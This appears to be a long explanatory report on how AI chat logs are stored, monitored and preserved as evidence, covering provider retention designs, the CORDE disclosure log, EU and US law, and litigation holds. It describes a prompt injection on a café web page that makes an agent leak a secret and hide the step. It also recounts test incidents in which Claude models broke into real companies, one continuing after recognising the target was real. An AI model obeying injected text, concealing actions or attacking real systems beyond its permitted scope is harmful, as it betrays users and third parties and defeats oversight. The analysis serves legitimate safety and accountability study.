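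Because these arrangements overlap, an investigator who wants a log has to establish the date, the model and the customer's settings before knowing whom to ask. If a company sent a request to Fable 5 in October 2026, Anthropic might have kept it for 30 days or kept no copy at all, depending on whether the company had qualified for the temporary exemption. That exemption covers a customer's internal applications, and some products built on Claude can extend it to their own business customers. The same company's requests in December might be stored in its own cloud account.

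### What each design stores, and who can read it

The table below compares the four arrangements. The last column assumes that the customer has turned on all the privacy options in Anthropic's new system. Customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate choices, so a customer may have only some of them.

| | Zero data retention at OpenAI | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
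|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored | None by OpenAI, apart from flagged images | Prompts and answers, for at least 30 days | Prompts and answers; the announcement gives no period | Prompts and answers, over a "rolling window" of unstated length |
| Where | In the customer's own records, if it keeps any | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud | On the customer's systems, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's cloud account |
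| Who holds the keys | The customer, for its own records | The provider's side, unless an eligible customer chooses to manage them | The customer | The customer |
| Who gets an alert | OpenAI learns the type of activity | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who can read the text | The customer, if it kept a copy | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |

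Anthropic's new system sends each alert as a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can feed into its usual monitoring software. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses, so the team can see that something looks wrong but not what anyone wrote. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or as a service managed by Google, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays inside its environment, so an investigator may need that company's records too.

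In both new designs, the provider's automated system has to work on the customer's decrypted conversations at some point, because software can't search text that it can't read. The promise that no employee can read them therefore depends on what that software does with them and on who can change it. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who considers such systems perfectly feasible and thinks the difficulty lies in verifying them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, names trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

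A limit on each alert does not by itself limit what a provider could learn from many alerts. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that Private Safety Processing limits what each review can disclose, but that the total over repeated reviews remains an open issue. An alert that can take one of 32 values, say eight categories at four levels of severity, carries at most five bits of information. A provider that reviewed the same conversation 1,000 times, with a different question each time, could in principle extract 5,000 bits, enough for about 600 characters of plain text. Nobody has accused OpenAI of doing this.

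### When a customer's agent harms an outsider

To see how these designs affect evidence, suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to answer its email. On 1 October a man writes to the agency, posing as a tenant's brother, and the agent sends him the tenant's new address. She had moved to get away from him, and on 10 October he attacks her. On 20 November she learns how he found her, and her lawyer writes to the agency the same day. The tenant has no contract with the AI provider and may not know which one the agency uses.

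The email probably survives in two mailboxes, so she can prove that the agent disclosed her address. The AI log could help explain why it did. Most of the blame falls on the agency if it had instructed the agent to be as helpful as possible to relatives, but the provider may share the blame if the agency had forbidden the agent to give out any address and the model failed to follow that instruction.

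With ordinary zero data retention, only the agency could have the log. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, the provider would have had the text until at least 31 October, 20 days before the lawyer's letter. The provider might have kept it longer if it had been flagged, but Anthropic monitors for things like cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials, and an address in a polite email resembles none of these. With either of the newer systems, the text would be in storage that the agency controls, if the agency still had it.

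The agency has the clearest reason to delete the log, which is the best evidence against it if its own instructions caused the disclosure. But if the model ignored a clear instruction, the agency will want to keep the log. Because the log is in the customer's storage, the provider cannot erase it to keep it out of court. An agency might also lose the log without any bad motive. Anthropic charges nothing for its system, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage, so a small firm may choose the shortest retention period it can.

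A customer can make a whole encrypted archive unreadable by destroying one key. OpenAI warns in its guidance on customer-managed keys for its workspaces that if a customer loses or permanently revokes a key, the data is irretrievable by design, and attaching a new key won't help. If stored safety data works the same way, a lawyer who asks the agency to preserve its files should also ask it to preserve the keys.

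A court would need to direct its main order at the agency, which controls both the storage and the keys. An order against the AI provider could produce account records and, from OpenAI, the category and severity of any alert. An order against the cloud company might produce only encrypted files. If the agency used the version of Private Safety Processing that stores text on OpenAI's servers, the court would need orders against both OpenAI and the agency, because OpenAI could delete the files and the agency could destroy the key.

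The woman would be in a better position if the agent had done something the monitors are designed to detect, such as breaking into her employer's database. The agency would then have received an alert, and copies of it might survive in the agency's security software after the conversation was deleted. OpenAI would also have a record of the alert's category and severity, which the agency couldn't erase. A court that found a serious alert without the conversation text would at least know that something was missing and could ask when it disappeared. According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go directly to the customer, but the announcement doesn't specify whether Anthropic keeps a record of them. If Anthropic keeps no record, the customer also controls the evidence that an alert was issued.

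Gogia concludes that zero data retention shifts the burden of forensic work rather than removing it. He also points out that OpenAI never claimed Private Safety Processing was a forensic record for businesses. That is fair to OpenAI, but injured outsiders still depend on the record-keeping of a company they may be about to sue.

### CORDE: a log of everything that leaves

Shiina and colleagues, of the company Acompany, proposed a different arrangement in November 2026. Their prototype, CORDE, runs the AI model and the agent inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer isolated by hardware so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Under a rule they call "confine or declare", a user's data stays inside unless the system first records exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and why.

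Before sending a prompt, the user's software checks which program will receive it. The hardware supplies a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, and the user's software compares this with the fingerprint of the version that the user or an auditor has approved. The check also identifies the log in which the program will record its disclosures. If the log were not identified, a provider could record disclosures accurately in one log and show the user another.

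Once the prompt is inside, the program attaches the user's identity to it and to anything derived from it, such as a summary or a search query. To run a web search for the agent, the program must submit the query, the recipient and a reason to the log, which runs in a separate trusted execution environment. The program can send the query only after the log confirms the entry, only to the stated recipient, and only once. The search results also carry the user's identity, so the program needs a new entry before it can pass them to anyone else.

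The logging system numbers each user's entries consecutively. When a user requests their entries, they supply a new random code, and the system signs a statement containing that code and the latest entry number, say 57. The code prevents anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one. The user's software then checks that it has all 57 entries and that every signature is valid. If someone has removed or altered entry 31, the check fails. The log is therefore tamper-evident, meaning that the operator can still destroy entries but can't then present the remainder as complete.

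Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with an invented secret. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number and told it not to send the number to any outside service. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to open a second address containing the number and to leave this step out of the answer. The agent opened the address and told the user only that the café was open from 7 am to 7 pm.

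The log contained the outgoing request with the secret in it, whereas an ordinary transcript would have looked harmless, as in EchoLeak. The user reported the strange address to the provider without repeating the secret, and the provider started a second AI agent inside the protected environment. This agent read the saved conversation, including the web page, and reported that the instruction had come from the page, not the user. The report did not contain the secret, and the system logged the report before the provider received it.

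This is an attractive model for investigations because the provider got a causal explanation without reading the conversation. But it is one run on made-up data, and the published transcript gives reasons for caution. The recorded reason for the leak was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would be equally true of almost any request the agent made. The contents and the recipient were therefore useful evidence, but the reason was close to worthless. The investigating agent left out the secret because its instructions told it to, and there was no separate mechanism to remove it. If it had included the secret, the provider would have received it, and the user could only have proved this from the log afterward. The investigating agent also has to read the same malicious page that misled the first agent, and could in principle be misled too.

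Shiina and colleagues found that the log added little time when they ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents work with imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. Writing the log entries took 0.80 seconds per task, or about 0.5% of the total. All 13,402 requests that reached the imitation services matched an entry in the log. The comparison system also ran in a trusted execution environment, so these figures don't include any time the environment adds. The percentages are also low partly because the agent was fairly slow. If a faster one finished the same work in 15 seconds, the 0.80 seconds would be about 5% of the total.

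CORDE replaces trust in the provider's staff with trust that the hardware works as its makers promise, that somebody competent audits the code, and that the login system identifies users correctly. It also assumes, without checking, that the software running the model keeps users' data apart. Finally, it assumes that a provider will avoid any cheating that users could detect, for fear of damaging its reputation. That may hold for a large company with a future to protect, but it is less convincing for one like Character.AI in its last months.

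CORDE also can't ensure that the records survive. If enough of the log's servers crash, its keys are lost and users get an error when they ask for their entries. A deliberate shutdown could look the same to them. The log can't control what a recipient does with the data, or stop a provider from hiding a message in an innocent-looking entry. It records only what leaves the system, so if a chatbot encourages a user to harm themselves, the log has no entry for it, though the encrypted conversation may still exist.

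For the woman in the letting agency example, such a log would have an entry with her address and the man's email address, and the agency couldn't rewrite it undetected. But the right to inspect the log belongs to the user, here the agency or its employee, and the provider can't read entries about messages to third parties. She would still need a court to make the agency retrieve the entries. Her lawyer could then check the signatures instead of taking the agency's word that the set was complete.

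### Three break-ins found in old records

In July 2026, a case involving a provider's own records made the value of keeping full text clearer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching the stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

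In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

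The break-ins were discovered only because Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 runs of its own models, six of which were involved in the incidents. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The earliest incident dated from April, at least 84 days before the search began. Nobody had flagged the runs at the time, so evidence of it would have been gone if Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, as it does with most of its business customers' text from these models. Keeping the transcripts did not stop the attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time or reviewing them more thoroughly would have helped expose the problem sooner.

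The transcripts also let Anthropic distinguish between three break-ins that might have looked similar from outside. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in all four runs, and continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was 2026. The research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. These differences need different fixes, and the victims' server logs would have shown almost nothing about them. Anthropic could also compare each model's reasoning with what it did next.

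Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of what happened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic says they used an open path and did not deliberately try to escape. Which description is right affects how worried people should be about the models, and an independent reviewer would need the transcripts to decide. Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that would include access to all the transcripts.

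These tests reveal a weakness in relying on alerts. An automated monitor can report only what its designers thought to look for, and Anthropic went back to its transcripts because another company's accident had raised a new question. If customers stored the logs, the provider would have to describe the new problem to them, and each customer would have to search its own archive, if it had kept one. The tests don't prove that providers should hold their customers' text, however, because they were Anthropic's own and contained no customer's secrets.

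## What the law says about deleting, keeping and copying logs

Anthropic could keep its own test transcripts for months, but privacy law limits how long a company may keep conversations with real users. Newer AI safety laws encourage longer retention, but most require companies to report an incident, which they can do without keeping the conversation. Neither the EU nor California sets a fixed retention period for ordinary chatbot conversations. Companies choose their own periods, such as 30 days or two years, within limits that the law states only in general terms.

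### Deletion under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it. It protects personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Almost everything in a chat log is personal data if the log is attached to a user's account.

Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR give companies reason to delete data. Under data minimisation, a company may hold only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so a provider has to choose one and be able to justify it to a regulator. It can justify keeping saved chats for years, since users want to return to them, and it can probably justify holding a flagged conversation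 while it investigates abuse. It would struggle to justify keeping everyone's deleted chats for five years on the grounds that a few users might come to harm.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle stops applying once nobody can identify the person, which helps to explain why providers' policies let them keep de-identified copies longer than anything else. But the GDPR still applies to a chat stripped of its account name if someone can work out who wrote it, for instance because the user mentioned their school, their illness and their sister's name. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even after a company has replaced names with codes or combined many people's records.

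Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased when, for example, the company no longer needs it, they withdraw the consent the company relied on, or the company never had a right to the data. The company must act without undue delay and respond within a month, though it can take two months more if requests are complex or numerous. If a person used the model through another company's app, the request normally goes to the app's owner, who must then instruct the AI provider to erase the data.

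### When a company may refuse to delete

Two of Article 17's exceptions are especially relevant after someone has come to harm. A company may keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation, and data needed to bring or defend a legal claim. The legal obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a US court order does not qualify on its own. The order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats in 2025 eventually excluded European data.

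The GDPR's exception for legal claims is broader, but it covers only the data the claim needs. A provider that expects a lawsuit over one conversation can't use the exception to keep the user's whole history, and the mere possibility that any user might sue one day doesn't justify keeping everyone's. The exception also permits the company to keep data without requiring it to, so it doesn't prevent the company from deleting a conversation that would hurt it as evidence.

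Article 18 partly fills this gap. A person can require a company to keep data it no longer needs if the person needs it for a legal claim. The company must then store the data, but without the person's consent it may use it only for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for important public interests. It must also tell the person before it lifts the restriction. Someone harmed by a chatbot can therefore get something close to a preservation order without going to a judge.

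The right helps only if the person knows about it and uses it before the data disappears. Someone who has just deleted their chats during a bad week is unlikely to be thinking about litigation.

Article 18 can also help people who never used the AI system. In the earlier example, a letting agency's AI agent sent a tenant's new address to a man who then attacked her. If this had happened in the EU, the address in the agency's log would have been her personal data. She could have required the agency to keep the entries about her for her claim, even though the log belonged to someone else's account.

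### The right to a copy, and why it ends at death

Under Article 15, people can ask a company whether it holds data about them and get a copy. The company again usually has one month to respond. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided the case of a German patient who wanted their dental records because they suspected mistakes in their treatment. The court held that the first copy must be free and that the patient did not have to give a reason, so people can also use this right when they are planning to sue.

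An access request can give users more than they see in the app. In 2017 the same court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. A safety score that a provider's software attaches to a user's conversation is fairly similar, so it probably belongs in the copy too. The system prompt probably doesn't, because the same text is used in millions of conversations and isn't about any one user. Companies can also withhold material to protect other people's rights or, in some cases, their own trade secrets. A user may therefore learn that a filter rated a conversation as dangerous, but not how the filter worked.

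The tenant could use this right as well. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a company must normally name the actual recipients of a person's data if that person asks. The agency would have to tell her who had received her address from it, and its AI provider would count as a recipient. She might therefore learn which provider to write to, which would otherwise be hard to find out.

None of these rights passes to a family under the GDPR itself, because the regulation protects only living people and treats access and erasure as a person's control over their own information. One of its introductory recitals leaves data about the dead to national law. Denmark, for instance, applies the GDPR's rules for ten years after a death, and other countries give heirs or relatives some rights. Whether a family can inherit the account is a separate legal question.

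After a user dies, the GDPR no longer requires the provider to delete their data, but it also gives no one the right to demand a copy or insist that the provider keep it. It still gives some protection to living people whom the log mentions. If a son wrote at length about his mother before he died, those passages are her personal data, and she could ask for them. The provider would have to find them first, and she would see only fragments of the conversation.

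### California's deletion right

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents similar rights against larger companies. A company must tell people how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it decides, and may not keep the information longer than reasonably necessary. It has 45 days to answer a deletion request and can extend this to 90.

California's right to delete covers information that a company collected from the consumer. A user's messages clearly qualify, but the company produces a safety score itself, so it may be able to keep the score after deleting the conversation. The right to know what a company holds is wider, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that it includes inferences the company has drawn about someone. A Californian could therefore learn about a score that they may not be able to have deleted.

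The exceptions resemble the GDPR's. A company can keep information it needs for security, for fixing faults, for complying with the law or for legal claims. Under the Act, police with an open case can also tell a company not to delete someone's information for 90 days while they seek a court order or warrant, and they can renew this for good cause. Users have no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 18, so a Californian who needs a log for a lawsuit can ask for a copy but can't use the Act to make the company preserve the original.

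### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the clearest duties to keep records. They apply to systems the Act classes as "high-risk", including AI that screens job applicants, marks students' work or assesses credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products.

Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The Act specifies what the records must contain only for systems that recognise people from a distance, such as by their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result. The provider of another kind of system, such as a CV-screening tool, might therefore argue that times,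 versions and error messages are enough, even though they wouldn't show why the tool rejected a particular applicant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. The deployer's duty is useful where a customer stores the logs and its AI provider keeps nothing. For example, a bank using a high-risk system couldn't delete its logs after a week to save on storage.

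The six-month minimum in Article 19 applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure applies unless a legal obligation requires the data to be kept. If a rejected applicant asks for erasure after two months, each rule therefore appears to depend on the other. The provider could argue that the six-month minimum is a legal obligation, so erasure has to wait. The applicant could point to Article 2(7) of the Act, which leaves the GDPR unaffected. The provider's reading seems better, because the minimum would protect very little evidence if anyone could cancel it on request.

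### When the logging rules start, and whether they cover chatbots

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the delay mainly to unfinished technical standards.

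The duties apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to Cooley, the test applies to the type and model, so further units of an unchanged model are exempt too. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never have to keep these logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

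A general chatbot is mostly outside these rules, whatever the date. Classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Companies sell ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for general use, and companionship and emotional support are not on the list of high-risk uses. The list includes emotion recognition, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the definition requires biometric data such as a face or voice. A chatbot that infers despair from typed messages therefore doesn't meet the definition, though one that infers it from the sound of a user's voice might.

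The Act's logging rules can apply to a general chatbot if someone puts it to a high-risk use. An employer that adapts one to rank job applicants can take on the provider's duties. A private person who uses a chatbot at home has no such duties, because the Act excludes personal use from its definition of a deployer. The logging rules will therefore help someone who missed out on a job because of a faulty screening tool much more than the parents of a teenager who died after months of conversation with a chatbot.

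### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days in most other cases. After reporting, it must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This last requirement may be the most useful part of the article for investigators, because a provider might otherwise update a model before anyone outside has examined it.

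The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The amendments did not change that date, but they postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk. On a natural reading, Article 73 has been in force since August but covers almost no systems.

The companies behind the main chatbots have a separate duty under Article 55, which covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes their obligation to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, has been able to enforce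 it since August 2026.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models details one way to comply with the Act. Signatories commit to look for incidents in sources such as news coverage and user reports. Their own incident reports should cover the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. They should also analyse the root cause, including the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs and safeguard failures that contributed.

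The deadlines again run from two to 15 days, with a limit of ten days for a death. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company then updates its report every four weeks until the incident is resolved and files a final one within 60 days of the resolution. It keeps the related documents for at least five years. Signatories also keep records of their wider safety work for at least ten years, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

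According to a recital of the code, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of an incident, so companies need to document it beforehand. But the code sets no minimum period for keeping users' conversations. If a provider copies a transcript into its incident file, the five-year rule should protect that copy. If the transcript no longer exists, the provider can keep documents about the conversation for five years without having the conversation itself.

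It is also uncertain whether Article 55 requires a provider to report the death of one person who had used its chatbot. The definition of a serious incident favours reporting, because it covers any death that an AI system indirectly leads to. But the code's safety chapter concerns models and their systemic risks, so a provider could argue that the cause lay in features of its app, such as memory, and not in the model. It could also argue that the conversation did not lead to the death. The provider judges this first, using evidence that outsiders can't check.

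The reports themselves may not help much. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive causes for the final report. It includes the incident's start and end dates but doesn't define either, so the "end date" could be the day the harm stopped or the day the company fixed the system. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, providers don't yet have a standard way to disclose evidence to outside investigators.

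### The AI Office's power to stop deletion

The 2026 amendments created a more direct way to save a log. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act. A company that disobeys can face a fine. With some exceptions, the power covers AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether or not they are high-risk.

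The AI Office would still need a question about compliance with the Act. After a death, it might ask whether a chatbot had exploited a user's age or disability in a way that caused significant harm, which Article 5 has banned since February 2025. A retention order could then preserve conversations that no logging rule protects. The order would also be a legal obligation under EU law, so it should override a request for erasure. But somebody has to alert the AI Office before the provider's deletion period ends. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so a family suing for damages could not simply ask it for the file.

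No case of that kind has yet tested the power, but the AI Office has begun asking companies about other incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told the office about the July break-in at Hugging Face. Herbosch considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover an unreleased model like the one in Anthropic's third break-in, although the code's safety commitments also cover development.

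*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions concern the companies' overall safety practices. The companies would need good internal records to answer them well, but they could give useful answers without disclosing any user's chats.

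### What US states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
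- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report can be short, and it gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the model was being used internally.

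Most harms to individual users fall outside this definition. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot is far below that threshold, and few people would describe it as a loss of control of the model. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so even it might not qualify unless OpenAI's models had deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes.

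New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version set a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor could in principle ask whether a developer keeps the records it would need after an incident, but an annual audit can't preserve chats that are deleted within 30 days.

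Laws on companion chatbots deal more directly with the harms that families have sued over. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring users to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made and describe their procedures. The reports must leave out anything that identifies a user, so they can't show whether a particular teenager was referred. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts but no comparable annual report.

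| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Automatic logs for at least six months, once the logging rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, under the code | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | Incident documents for at least five years |
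| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No duty to keep users' conversations |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No duty to keep users' conversations |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and procedures | Yearly from July 2027 | No duty to keep users' conversations |

An operator under SB 243 must at least count its referrals, so it needs some record of them. If it keeps a dated entry for each account, a family's lawyer could check whether the chatbot ever referred the user to help. But a running total would also satisfy the reporting rule, and it wouldn't show whether a particular user received a referral.

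### An erasure request a week before the harm comes to light

Suppose a man in Ghent has asked a general-purpose chatbot how to stop taking a blood-thinning drug. On 2 March he asks the provider to erase all his conversations. On 4 March he has a stroke. His daughter finds a screenshot of the chatbot's advice on 9 March, and a lawyer acting with his authority writes to the provider the same day. The provider will purge the chats by 1 April under its own policy, and it has until 2 April under the GDPR to respond to his erasure request.

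Until the letter arrives, the provider doesn't know of any claim. It must erase the conversations without undue delay and can't keep them in case something has happened. If it finished erasing them on 5 March, it acted lawfully, and the screenshot may be all that survives of the text. A provider that erases promptly is therefore more likely to have destroyed the evidence than one that takes the full month.

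If the chats still exist on 9 March, the lawyer should withdraw the erasure request for the relevant ones and invoke Article 18. The table is based on a letter that does both.

| Record | From 2 to 8 March | From 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation about the drug | Must erase | Must keep, with use restricted |
| Unrelated conversations | Must erase | Must still erase |
| Safety scores and review notes about him | Must erase, unless it still needs them for safety work | Must keep those relevant to the claim |
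| Model version, system prompt and filter settings | May keep | May keep |
| Proof of the erasure request | May keep | May keep |

The provider may use the restricted conversation to defend itself, but not to train a model or personalise his account. A relevant chat could be mistaken for an unrelated one. For example, a conversation about his diet might look irrelevant until a doctor points out that some foods affect the drug. The lawyer should therefore describe the claim broadly, or ask for a copy of everything before the provider erases anything.

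An erasure request doesn't cover records that aren't about him, such as the system prompt and the filter settings, so the provider can keep them. Even if the conversation is gone, these records could help to establish which model gave the advice and what instructions it had. But no rule on automatic logs requires the provider of a general chatbot to keep them.

The stroke is serious harm to his health. If Article 55 covers the model and the provider finds it likely that the advice contributed, the provider should report the incident by 24 March under the code. It would have to keep the incident documents for five years, and the legal-obligation exception should let it retain any personal data needed for them. If the lawyer also complained to the AI Office, an order to retain the data could preserve the conversation even if the Article 18 request was defective.

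If the man had died on 4 March, the GDPR would no longer require the provider to finish the erasure, nor would it still give anyone the right to stop it. Unless national law gave his daughter such a right, or a court or the AI Office stepped in, the provider could choose whether to let its ordinary purge run on 1 April.

The result would also be different if he had planned to hurt someone and asked for erasure to hide evidence. Once the provider learned of the attack, it could refuse to delete conversations necessary for a legal claim, because the exception isn't limited to the user's own claims. The victim could invoke Article 18 only for data about herself. If he had never mentioned her, she would have to go through the police or a court.

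In California, the provider would have had 45 days, until 16 April, to answer the original request. The Act would have let it keep the conversation for legal claims after 9 March. But the man could not have used privacy law to make the provider keep it, so his lawyer would have had to rely on the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

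## How courts stop deletion and order logs handed over in bulk

In the United States, a provider that expects a lawsuit has a duty to keep evidence for it, which can include chat logs it would otherwise delete. The largest test of that duty for chatbots so far is a copyright case in which a court stopped OpenAI from erasing deleted chats for several months in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company over its use of their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it repeats them to users. Nobody in the case was hurt, but much of the argument would apply to any case that requires logs in bulk.

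### When the duty to keep evidence begins

A company must preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit. The publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs in court, cite a 2001 appeals court ruling, *Fujitsu v. Federal Express*, for this rule (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also cite *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), which requires the company to suspend its routine deletion and put in place a "litigation hold" that tells staff to keep anything relevant.

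A company's duty to preserve chat logs can begin before a judge orders it. A lawyer's letter is normally enough to start the duty, and a news report linking a death to the company's chatbot might be. A vague expectation that some user will sue one day is not enough, because a company with a billion users could then never delete anything.

The duty covers roughly what the other side could demand in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The judge considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. In a lawsuit over a user's death, that user's complete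 log would easily pass this test because it is central to the case and easy to copy, but millions of strangers' conversations would be much harder to justify.

Losing evidence that a party had a duty to keep is called spoliation, and Rule 37(e) sets the penalties when the evidence is electronic. The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the evidence and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling the jury to presume it was unfavourable or deciding the case against that party.

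In the earlier example of the chat deleted on 1 March, the purge on 31 March probably broke no rule, because the family's lawyer didn't write until April. If the letter had instead arrived on 21 March, but nobody had passed it to the engineers and the purge had run anyway, a judge could let the family tell the jury about the deletion and stop the company from arguing that the chat was harmless. To get the harsher penalties, the family would have to show that someone let the purge run in order to get rid of the chat, even though they lose the same evidence whether or not it was intentional.

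A court order protects evidence better because, under Rule 37(b), a judge can punish a company for disobeying it without finding that the company meant to destroy evidence. An order also settles any argument about what the company should have kept, which helps explain why the publishers wanted one.

### The order of 13 May 2025

The Times sued OpenAI on 27 December 2023 and four weeks later asked it in writing to preserve ChatGPT's output and records of how people used it. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that it could not feasibly keep everything indefinitely. OpenAI says the Times then raised no objection for ten months, but the publishers cite an email the Times sent on 5 March.

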